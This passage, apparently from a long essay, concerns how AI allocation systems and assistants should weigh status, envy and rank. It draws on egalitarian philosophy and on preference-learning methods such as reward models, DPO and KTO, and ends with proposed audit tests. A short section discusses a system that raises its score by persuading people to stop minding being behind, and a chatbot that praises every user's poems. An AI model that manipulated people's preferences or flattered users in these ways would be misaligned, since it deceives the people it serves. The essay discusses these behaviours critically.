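That objection is about whether equality achieved this way has any value, and a designer who gives it some value can still choose sensibly. Parfit compares three outcomes: one with everyone at 150, one with half at 199 and half at 200, and one with half at 101 and half at 200. Most people who value both equality and total welfare would rank the second best and the third worst. If we score one person from each half, a β of 0.1 gives 300, 398.9 and 291.1, which matches that ranking. Any β between about 0.01 and 99 also matches it, so agreement about cases like these hardly narrows down the weight.

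It is less clear that levelling down helps job applicants in the way Brighouse and Swift describe. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If the differences in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs.

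Suppose a lottery decides who gets the three jobs. The seven people who had no chance now have a 30% chance each, while the other three fall from certainty to 30%. Tyssedal thinks the possibility of doing better under a different method is too slight to count as a benefit. That seems too strict when the chance is as high as 30%, but the lottery only redistributes the same three jobs.

A better justification for levelling here is that it can save effort. If each of the ten gives up 2 points of welfare taking extra courses purely to outrank the others, banning the courses saves 20 points, whoever gets the jobs. The saving is smaller if the courses also teach people something useful.

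Levelling down can leave less educated people with fewer opportunities, the outcome it was meant to prevent, because some highly educated people start new industries that employ others. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, gives the example of a policy that opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others they could have had. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, also holds that the argument for levelling down fails on its own terms, and would pay more attention to the benefits of education unrelated to rank.

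Cass (2023) explains in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* why the argument suits some goods better than others. A degree's value depends on rank only because of how employers choose and how many jobs there are. A government could require employers to consider only the qualifications a job needs, or it could encourage job creation. Neither approach would work for first place in a race, because first place means being ahead of everyone else.

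Drissen's *A Losing Game* describes contests for many positional goods as win-lose rather than zero-sum. One person can gain only if another loses, but the gain and the loss may differ in size. Levelling can therefore raise or lower the total, depending on the good.

| Good | Does levelling down help those below? |
|---|---|
| Votes | Yes. Taking away one person's extra votes gives everyone else more influence. |
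| Lawyers in a lawsuit | Often. If both sides have to spend less, the poorer side has a better chance and both save money. |
| Education as a route to a fixed number of jobs | Only if it changes who gets the jobs or saves wasted effort. |
| Education for its own sake, and health care | Rarely. Those at the top lose something valuable, and those below seldom gain from it. |
| First place in a race | No. If everyone ties, nobody has what the winner wanted. |

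### Objections to hierarchy itself

So far, the case for levelling has depended on what people want or how they feel. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is mainly about how people treat one another, object to some hierarchies even if nobody minds them. In the Social Science Research Council's *Durable Social Hierarchies*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes three kinds of hierarchy. In hierarchies of power, some people can order others about. In hierarchies of status, some are honoured and others despised. In hierarchies of standing, some people's interests count for more when others make decisions.

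Anderson uses racially segregated schools as an example. Equal funding would not have made them equal, because the point of segregation was to mark black people as inferior. A system that compared only the schools' laboratories and teaching would miss this. A survey might miss it too, because people at the bottom of a hierarchy may have stopped minding their position.

Preference aggregation can itself create a hierarchy of standing, because a system that adds up the utilities in Russell's model gives extra weight to the welfare of the more status-minded person.

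None of this requires counting envy. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson complains that Dworkin's definition of equality as an "envy-free" distribution of resources encourages the suspicion that egalitarians are merely envious. Scanlon, whom Cass quotes, thinks avoiding stigma can be a reason to take benefits away from the better-off even when nobody else can have them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny uses social equality to justify democracy, arguing that if everyone has an equal say in the laws, obeying them doesn't mean being subordinate to the people who made them.

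On this view, only some differences in rank are objectionable. Cass focuses on civic status, a person's rank as a citizen. A famous violinist can have far more admirers than other people without being a higher class of citizen, as long as everyone has the same basic rights and wealth doesn't buy too much power. Economic growth also can't provide more civic status. Second-class citizens who become twice as rich are still second-class citizens, even though they may live much better.

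The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that levelling would make people care less about rank. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people judge themselves by comparison with others and tend to give most weight to the things they are good at. If a government made all incomes equal, people would compare their looks or their gift for languages instead. They would also have one fewer thing they might be good at, so removing an inequality could make it harder for some of them to feel proud of themselves.

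That is a serious objection to levelling incomes in the hope of ending envy. It is a much weaker defence of unequal civic status, since being good at languages doesn't compensate someone for losing the vote. Cass similarly points out that winning a Paralympic event may greatly increase a disabled athlete's self-respect, but other people may still treat the athlete as inferior outside sport.

Maintaining equal civic status can also take continuing effort. Threet observes in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that people with prestigious jobs often marry people they met through study or work. Over time, this can concentrate power and influence in a small social circle, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

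The relational argument works better as a limit on the system's choices than as a weight in its score. If equal standing were only one term in the sum, the preferences of a large enough majority could outweigh it. The system should give everyone's own welfare the same weight and refuse any option that takes away someone's basic rights, however many people would enjoy the result. Within that limit, it can let people win races and become famous.

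### The case for ignoring rank

A system that ignores rank gives an extra unit of benefit the same weight whoever receives it. Hill and Ward compete for the grant only on how much good the money would do. Nobody gets more by being envious, which fits Harsanyi's view that goodwill toward people doesn't oblige anyone to satisfy their ill will toward others. Hill's families also gain nothing by exaggerating how much they would mind losing their lead, because the city never asks them about it.

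A system that ignores status goods may miss real suffering. Adam Smith observed that in much of Europe a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass suggests a smartphone, a credit card and an address as modern equivalents, since people who lack them may struggle to be taken seriously. Cass also retells a story from Scanlon in which a woman tried to get her granddaughter's welfare payments restored and was turned away. Her neighbour then went in designer clothes and apparently succeeded.

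Much of this harm is to people's own welfare, so a system that ignores rank should still count it. The granddaughter needed the money no matter what other people had. The best remedy would be an office that pays people what they are owed regardless of their clothes, which is cheaper and fairer than giving everyone a designer coat.

The pain of being behind remains. A system that ignores rank can't count this pain in its score. Steps such as not publishing a league table would remove only some of it, and the rest is a drawback of the policy.

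Critics can also say that ignoring rank leaves people free to waste money competing for it. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) predicts that such competition will become more prominent as societies get richer, and warns that rich societies may then be less peaceful than many people assume.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the system controls. A system that decides for everyone at once would stop the race for rank because it is wasteful, as with the towers of San Gimignano. A chatbot that serves one customer at a time has no such reason to stop the race, and if the customer's rivals have chatbots too, it helps speed the race up. For such systems, a policy of ignoring rank has to include the discount on the user's gain that corresponds to a tax on positional spending.

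### Changing what people want

All three policies take the desire for status as given. A fourth course is to weaken the desire or make it easier to satisfy.

The mildest version is to add more activities in which people can gain status, so that more people can be good at something they care about. Freiman points out that this takes money, since film festivals, laboratories and sports leagues all cost money to run. Economic growth can therefore improve people's self-respect even if nobody's place in the income ranking changes. If an AI system paid for a chess club or a music centre, people could still choose not to go, so this version raises few worries about manipulation.

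Persuading people to care less about status is more controversial. Phil Goetz held that a friendly AI serves the goals people already have and doesn't "correct" them. Anyone who allows such correction needs a rule for telling mistaken goals from real ones, and a bad rule could lead an AI to correct many other goals too. Goetz also rejected the suggestion that people want status only for what it brings, because some people who could use their status to get other things still prefer to pursue more of it.

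One commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that they didn't want an AI to talk the whole world into new values, but were happy to persuade their friends to enjoy games that everyone can win. This distinction is reasonable because a friend is one influence among many, and the listener can argue back and perhaps change the friend's mind. A single AI system could press the same view on hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would be less skilled at persuasion than the system.

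A second reply is that nobody can leave these desires untouched, because the desires depend on circumstances that people create. Cass notes that in Maoist China, great wealth attracted stigma and poverty could signal commitment to the cause. Cass also cites a proposal for schools to teach that there is no good reason to link social acceptance to brand-name clothes. If a city makes parents care more about rank by publishing a league table, then choosing not to publish one isn't obviously a greater interference with their values.

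Russell warned that a machine's influence on people becomes dangerous when it can raise its score by making them easier to satisfy. Suppose envy lowers the score of each of 1,000 families by 3 points. For the same money, a city could build a park that adds 2 points per family or run a campaign that persuades the families not to mind being behind. If the system counts how the families feel afterwards, the campaign scores 3,000 points and the park 2,000, so the city runs the campaign. If it scores both options by the preferences the families had before, the campaign gets nothing because they are still behind, and the city builds the park.

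Judging by earlier preferences shouldn't stop people from getting help they ask for. Someone tired of envying a sister might ask a chatbot how to stop, as they might ask a therapist. The wish to be less envious is then one of the person's own goals, so helping them is consistent with Goetz's principle. The system should not create that wish to make the person's preferences easier to satisfy.

The most radical version gives everyone the feeling of high status. Goetz's claim that this would destroy what people value seems too strong as psychology. Most students in a class can believe they are above average, and each may feel much as they would if it were true. The problem with giving everyone this feeling is that some people would be mistaken about their status.

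Brennan and Pettit's account of esteem makes the deception harder to excuse. If people could form good opinions of others whenever they liked, those opinions would no longer be evidence of anything, so they would not be the esteem that others wanted. A chatbot that admires every user's poems provides kind words but no esteem, and it may make honest praise from other people seem disappointing.

Taking turns is an alternative. In the three-person ranking, where the places are worth 2, 1 and 0, rotation gives each person an average of 1. The total stays at 3, so rotation shares status equally without creating more. It would suit chairing a committee much better than performing heart surgery.

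### Which policy follows from which answers

The choice between the three policies depends on whether envy and pride count, which of them is stronger, whether λ is above 1, what baseline the system uses and how much levelling reduces welfare. The table shows the results for Ann and Ben, who have 60 and 40 units of own welfare and would have equal amounts under levelling. Where envy and pride differ in strength, the difference is 0.2 for each unit of the gap between Ann and Ben.

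| Envy and pride | λ = 1, any baseline | λ = 2, counting from the present | λ = 2, counting from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't count, or are equally strong | Ignore | Preserve, unless levelling adds more than 6.7 units | Level, unless that loses more than 5 units |
| Count, and envy is stronger | Level, unless that loses more than 4 units | Preserve, unless levelling adds more than 4 units | Level, unless that loses more than 7 units |
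| Count, and pride is stronger | None of the three, because the sum favours a wider gap | Preserve, unless levelling adds more than 9.3 units | Level, unless that loses more than 3 units |

In the earlier example, the limit is 4 units when envy is stronger and λ is 1. If levelling would lose more than that, the system should leave the gap alone and decide by own welfare. With λ = 2 and the present as the baseline, Ann's loss counts double. Levelling is then better only if the resources do more good when shared, raising Ann and Ben's total from 100 units to more than 104.

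"Preserve" in the middle column means that the system protects what each person has, and their order, but only while the extra pain of a loss lasts. As that pain fades, the answer moves towards the one in the column for λ = 1.

The result is different when the baseline is what people are rightfully entitled to. If Ann fairly earned a lead of 10, the best division with λ = 2 is 55 and 45, whether envy or pride is stronger. The system should restore those entitlements, which may mean reducing a lead without removing it.

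A designer who ends up in the cell where none of the policies fits should ask again whether the pleasure of being ahead belongs in the sum, because counting it would mean taking everything from Ben to make Ann prouder.

Earlier arguments favoured leaving envy and pride out of decisions about who gets what, and using λ = 1 unless there is evidence of lasting harm. Those two choices lead to the top left-hand cell, but what "ignore" means in practice depends on the good.

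| Question | School grant | Job title | Luxury good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do envy and pride count? | No, but better teaching does | No, but earned respect does | No, but usefulness and beauty do |
| Is envy stronger than pride? | Makes no difference if neither counts | Makes no difference if neither counts | Makes no difference if neither counts |
| Is λ above 1? | No, but repeat the decision with 2 | Perhaps for the first year | No |
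| Which baseline? | None needed if λ is 1 | The present, for the first year | None needed if λ is 1 |
| What does levelling cost? | 1 point | A lot, if the title goes with real duties | Less than nothing if it stops a race |
| Policy | Ignore, and fund Ward | Ignore once any promised term ends | Ignore, and limit the race where possible |

Giving Ward the whole school grant scores 1 point higher than sharing it. Even if envy counted and exceeded pride by 0.2 per point of lead, Ward's lead of 3 would subtract only 0.6 points, so giving Ward everything would still score higher. It also scores higher with a λ of 2, because Hill's pupils lose only their lead.

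The city would need a stronger reason to limit what parents spend on private schools. Freiman's *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education* argues that the objections to unlimited spending apply even more strongly to a system with a cap. The relational argument would justify a limit if a few schools became the only route to political power, because their former pupils would then be a higher class of citizen.

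The job title belongs to whoever leads the surgeons' department. Ito would be the better leader for patients, so Ito should take over once any term the hospital promised Marsh has ended. The hospital can level the perks that come with the title. Giving every surgeon the title would be a poor way to level, because patients and nurses would no longer know who was in charge and the title would stop rewarding good work. Anderson's essay lists honorific titles among the practices that reinforce status hierarchies, and this title is easier to defend if it brings responsibility for the operating schedule but not a private dining room.

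Suppose 100 colleagues would each spend an extra £1,000 on a luxury good such as a watch to keep up with one another, and end up ranked as they were before. A system that allocated money for all of them would save £100,000 by preventing this spending. A shopping assistant that works for one of them can't do that, and refusing to sell a watch to someone who likes it would be high-handed. The assistant should help that person find a good watch, but a colleague's recent purchase is no reason to recommend a more expensive model.

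## Building the choice into AI systems and testing it

A designer who decides that a system should ignore rank still has to build it that way. Many existing systems already treat status in a way that nobody chose. Their treatment of it depends on how the developers pooled people's ratings, which earlier model they started from and whom the system works for.

### What pooled ratings add up to

Developers usually train a reward model on raters' pooled choices between answers, without data on who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rating but isn't among the model's inputs "hidden context". They prove that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

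The connection takes a few steps:

1. For each pair of answers, the pooled data contain one useful number, the share of raters who preferred the first.
2. The reward model gives every answer a score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more often it predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win.
3. Training raises the score of an answer that wins more often than predicted and lowers the score of one that wins less often.
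4. The scores settle when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average. Answers with higher average win rates therefore get higher scores.
5. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale, because each win means that a rater put one more rival below it.

The proof assumes unlimited ratings and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

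Siththaranjan and colleagues use raters' incomes to illustrate the problem. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

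Suppose 80 of 100 customers would each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, and the other 20 would each gain 10. Mentioning the grant would add 120 units in total, but it would lose the vote 80 to 20. If the 20 would gain only 2 units each, mentioning it would reduce the total by 40, but the ratings would be the same, so collecting more of them wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons.

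They also show that Borda count and average utility agree when people's disagreements are like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Conflicts over rank rarely meet this condition, because people near the top tend to be on one side and people near the bottom on the other.

### Sixty winners and forty losers

Suppose levelling would bring 60 people a gain of 1 each and 40 people a loss of 1 each. If the system counts losses double, levelling scores 60 − (2 × 40) = −20, so the system keeps the hierarchy. If the same 100 people vote, levelling wins by 60 to 40. A reward model trained on their choices would also score levelling higher, because it ranks options by Borda count, which is the same as a majority vote when there are only two options.

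The sum and the vote disagree only because of the loss weight, λ. Levelling scores +20 if λ is 1, and the sum agrees with the vote for any λ below 1.5. The evidence on rank supported a default of 1, with any extra pain fading over time. If the extra pain halves every year and the ordinary gains and losses continue, levelling is ahead overall by the fourth year.

In this case the vote gives a reasonable answer only by luck. Suppose the 40 would each lose 2 units of own welfare, perhaps because the city would pay for levelling by closing their clinic. Levelling would still win by 60 to 40, even though it would now do more harm than good.

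Adding a third option can reverse the result. Suppose raters also see a plan to widen the gap. Everyone thinks it is worse than leaving things alone, but the 40 still prefer it to levelling.

| Option | Wins against levelling | Wins against preserving | Wins against widening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Preserve | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Widen | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

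Preserving now gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 people prefer levelling. If levelling and preserving appear equally often, this happens whenever the plan to widen the gap makes up more than a fifth of the options raters see. A developer could therefore entrench a hierarchy just by including many unattractive variations on it.

All this assumes that people always pick the option that is better for them. In the standard model of ratings, people pick the better option more reliably the more it matters to them. They pick it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 unit and 88% of the time when it is 2. If the loss to each of the 40 is really 2 units, levelling gets 73% of the choices made by the 60 and 12% of those made by the 40. That is 48.6% overall, so levelling narrowly loses, as it does in the weighted sum.

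Inconsistent choices are some evidence of how strongly people feel, but they aren't reliable evidence. If the raters chose more carefully, as though every difference were three times as large, levelling would get 57%.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far training on such choices can fall short of the best possible average utility. The shortfall depends on c, a measure of how consistently people choose. When c is large, the best average can, in the worst case, be at least about c times what standard training achieves. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for an answer, or a mixture of answers, that no other answer beats in head-to-head comparisons. In its worst case, the best average is only about c/2 times what it achieves, and no method can guarantee a better ratio when each person makes a single comparison.

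Nash learning would choose levelling from the options in the table, because levelling beats both of the others. Removing the plan to widen the gap would not change this. But if people always chose what was better for them, Nash learning would choose levelling however much the 40 stood to lose.

### Averaging over types of people

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) sort people into types, each with its own reward function, and ask what a single system for all of them should maximize. They conclude that the natural choice is the average reward, weighted by the size of each type. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type would not work, because ratings show only how much better one answer is than another for a given person. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards would not change any of its ratings, but it could change which type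 was worst off.

Standard training doesn't maximize this average. In one of the paper's examples, the first type of user values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second type swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but standard training favours medium. It could likewise favour a compromise between levelling and preserving, even if hardly anyone wanted it much.

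The results also depend on which options raters see. Shirali and colleagues applied Borda count to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

Finding the average requires information about the raters. At a minimum, a developer needs to know which pairs of ratings came from the same person. This is enough for an approximate correction because it shows how much people differ. At the other extreme, a developer could get a rating from every type of rater for every pair of answers and use only the answer pairs on which all types agree.

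The 60-to-40 case shows why agreement is informative. Let five people represent the 100: three who would gain 1 from levelling and two who would feel a loss of 2. Under the standard model of ratings,

chance that all five choose levelling / chance that all five reject it = e^(3 − 4) = 0.37

The exponent is the sum of their gains and losses, which is −1 for five people or −20 for a hundred. We can therefore infer the sum from unanimous choices, but not from the majority vote. But these five people would all agree only about 2% of the time.

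The waste is hard to avoid in direct alignment, which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

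In a test with Llama-3-8B and three artificial user types, training on unanimous ratings raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Even a perfect average of people's preferences would include envy and pride unless the developer had already filtered them out, so it would not settle how to treat status. The method also infers strength of feeling from how consistently a person rates, so it can overestimate how strongly a careful rater feels. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of average a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

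### Whose past the model starts from

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from an existing model, the reference policy, and penalizes the new model for moving away from it. When there are two possible answers, the result is

new odds = reference odds × (odds in the ratings)^(1/s)

where s is the strength of the penalty. In the 60-to-40 case, the ratings favour levelling by odds of 1.5. Suppose the reference policy learned from documents that mostly defended the present hierarchy, so it recommends levelling only 30% of the time.

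| Strength of the penalty (s) | How often the new model recommends levelling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A strong penalty allows the old documents to outweigh the majority of raters. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general condition for this. With a weak penalty (s = 0.1, a common setting), the old documents would outweigh the majority here only if the reference policy recommended levelling less than 1.7% of the time. But a penalty this weak also nearly eliminates the answer that 40% of raters prefer.

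Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They show that the reference policy can pass its bias on to the trained model even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They replace the penalty with a term that encourages varied answers, so that the model gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. This reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% on two language models. Matching proportions makes sense for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but a city using it to decide who gets a single grant would be choosing at random, with the odds weighted by people's preferences.

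The people who produced the most past data have the most influence on the reference policy. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps conference paper reviewers by learning from past reviews. Senior researchers, people at leading institutions and native English speakers tend to write more reviews, so the assistant learns more from them.

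Suppose 100 senior reviewers wrote 20 reviews each and 400 junior reviewers wrote five each. The seniors are a fifth of the reviewers but wrote half the reviews. If 80% of the seniors' reviews are harsh and 20% of the juniors' are, a reference policy trained on all the reviews will be harsh 50% of the time. If each reviewer counts equally, the figure falls to 32%. Asking a representative sample of researchers to rate the assistant would not fully correct this, because the new model is penalized for departing from the reference policy.

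Stanford suggests building a reference policy for each reviewer and averaging them, or balancing the groups. Both make the estimates noisier because some people have written very little. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that dropping the penalty without replacing it makes the model always give the highest-scoring answer and ignore minority preferences.

### What the losses in KTO are

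Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model with a value function adapted from prospect theory. It builds in loss aversion only in a technical sense that has little to do with people losing status.

KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Its value function measures gains and losses by how much more or less likely the model is to give an answer than the reference policy is. The baseline measures how far the model has moved from that policy overall. The formula has no term for a person's position before and after a decision.

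The original λ becomes two weights, one for desirable answers and one for undesirable ones. Both are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. Doubling the weight on undesirable answers trains the model more strongly to avoid them, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest may help prevent toxic output.

In the 60-to-40 case, suppose all 100 people mark the policy they prefer as desirable and the other as undesirable, and the developer doubles the weight on undesirable marks. At the start of training, levelling gets a push of 60 − (2 × 40) = −20, the same as the weighted sum. But preserving gets 40 − (2 × 60) = −80, so the model still shifts towards levelling. The extra weight applies to everyone's disapproval, including from people who have no status to lose.

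Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the weights by how well the models performed, not by studying how people feel about losses, so their results are not evidence for or against giving extra weight to a surgeon's loss of rank. The models generally did better when desirable answers had slightly more total weight than undesirable ones. Halving the weight on desirable answers cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5.

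### A redistribution rule that won votes

Koster and colleagues trained an AI to win votes for its redistribution rule in an investment game. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted. A rule's chance of being used in a final paid block equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

The strongest rival paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes against this rival when all four players started equal and 54.5% when inequality was moderate. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4%, statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

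The simulated players used to train the AI help explain why it favoured the poor. In pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. One extra coin raises this ratio by 0.5 for a player who started with 2 coins, but by only 0.1 for one who started with 10. Because three of the four players were poor, the AI had a strong incentive to narrow the gap between rich and poor, even though its simulated voters never compared themselves with one another.

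Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players that only maximized their own returns. In unequal games, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed the majority, so the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. When 736 people compared the two rules, 57.2% voted for the one trained on imitations of real players.

The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees to share out the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule still won 62.4% of new players' votes. The human referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of their few coins.

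The same method could protect a hierarchy if the advantaged were in the majority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing votes could favour a majority over a minority, though they consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged.

Later work has changed both the training and the goal. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a system that started with a random rule and alternated between collecting people's votes and retraining. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. They also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway it. Hill's families could do this by overstating their concern for rank.

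*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) gives an AI the goal of maximizing the players' total surplus instead of their votes. Four players receive resources from a shared pool and decide how much to return, and the amount they return determines how much is available later. In one game, the rule gave players resources in proportion to what they returned. Three players became trapped in poverty, and only the fourth kept contributing. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where people exchange resources only with their neighbours, and considers the effect on inequality.

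Researchers could test whether players care about rank by keeping each player's own payout the same under both rules and changing only what the others receive. Any consistent preference between the rules would then come from concern about other people's payouts, and follow-up questions could separate envy from a sense of fairness.

### One system for everyone, or an assistant each

Job applications show what happens when many competitors each have an assistant that works only for them.

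Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter in one click for members who paid at least $8.95 a month. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, updated November 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs on the site.

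Workers with access to the letter-writing tool wrote letters that matched the job descriptions more closely, and their chance of a callback rose by about 5%, although that estimate isn't robust. Across the whole market, the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters got less for their effort, which is a positional externality.

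Cui and colleagues found no evidence that total hiring or workers' pay changed. The average job attracted about 51 bids and usually went to at most one worker, so a better letter could do little except move the job from one worker to another.

Employers then paid more attention to past work. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers. By making everyone's letters more alike, the assistants seem to have strengthened a hierarchy that was harder to climb. The study covers only eight months and two kinds of work, so the long-term effect could differ.

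Letters had also helped employers find good workers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site. Before language models were common, tailoring a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Once they were common, employers valued well-tailored letters much less.

Galdin and Silbert used data from before the change to simulate a market in which letters carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more. Total surplus (the combined benefit to workers and employers) fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing letters.

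A system that served the whole market could try to save applicants effort while still giving employers information about them. For example, it could replace letters with a short paid test and reserve some places near the top of the list for newcomers. An assistant that works for one applicant can't make either change, and if it refused to tailor the letter, its user would probably lose the job to someone whose assistant tailored theirs.

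The discount on positional gains therefore works better as a rule for every assistant in a market than as one assistant's policy. An assistant acting alone can still use it to choose between kinds of help that benefit the user about equally. For example, it could suggest that a job applicant spend an hour on a sample of real work, which also gives the employer information about the applicant, rather than on a fifth draft of the cover letter.

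### An audit for status effects

An audit starts with a record of the choices that could affect status. Stanford recommends writing down, for each design decision, which value it favours, which it sacrifices, who benefits, who is harmed and what the developer will do about the harm. For a system that handles status, the record should also contain:

- the good, the comparison group and the estimated range of θ
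- the preferences left out of the sum, with reasons
- the loss weight for each kind of loss, how long it applies and the baseline
- any weight on preserving the order or narrowing gaps
- who supplied the ratings, where they stand in the ranking and how often they saw each option
- the reference policy, whose data shaped it and the strength of the penalty
- whom the system serves, and who loses when it succeeds

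Before testing decisions, a developer can check for a conflict hidden in the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. It then calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain.

One test used two sets of ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when the sets were combined without labels. A low r² shows that something hidden is affecting the ratings but doesn't identify it, so the developer should ask some of the raters about their circumstances.

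Each of the following tests changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| What to change | Result to worry about | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts ahead (the swap test) | Whoever starts ahead stays ahead | Entrenchment |
| The reference policy, so that each past contributor counts equally | The recommendation changes | Entrenchment through old data |
| Add an option that takes from people at the top and helps nobody | The system chooses it | Forced levelling |
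| One person's reported envy | That person receives more | Rewarded envy |
| Whether an equally helpful answer also hurts a rival | The hurtful answer scores higher | Rewarded spite, which a model can learn from feedback |
| Add an option that nobody ranks first | The order of the other options reverses | A result that depends on the list of options |
| The share of people who have the assistant | Each user's benefit shrinks as others get one | A positional race |

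A tester can check for forced levelling by asking the system to choose between the present arrangement, in which Ann and Ben have 60 and 40, and an equal one, in which they have 40 each. Neither of them gains from the equal arrangement. If the system scores each option by subtracting 0.2 times the gap from the total, the present arrangement scores 96 and the equal one 80, so the system passes.

A test for rewarded envy starts with two people in Russell's model who each have a combined envy and pride of 0.1, then raises one person's figure to 0.5. This produces the earlier weights of 1.4 and 0.6, so the system fails the test.

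One test case is not enough, because many AI systems give different answers when asked the same question twice. The developer should first measure how often the decision changes when the input stays the same. Even if 200 swaps produce no changes, swaps could still change the decision as much as about 1.5% of the time.

As with the swap test, the developer should check whether a bad result has a good reason before fixing it. For example, an equal-weight reference policy may change a medical recommendation because it gives less weight to the most experienced doctors. If there is no such reason, the developer should correct entrenchment by lowering the loss weight, changing the baseline or using a more balanced reference policy. The developer should correct forced levelling by reducing the weight on the gap, and rewarded envy by filtering more strictly which preferences count.

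Some effects appear only after a system has been in use for a while. Slides from Stanford describe a loop in which people who get good help use an assistant more, which gives it more data about them and further improves its help. In one illustration, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The slides recommend simulating at least ten rounds before launch, checking results for each group every month, and starting an automatic review if one group's service becomes, say, twice as good as another's.

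The monthly check for a system that deals with status should include how often people change places, how many newcomers succeed and whether θ has risen.
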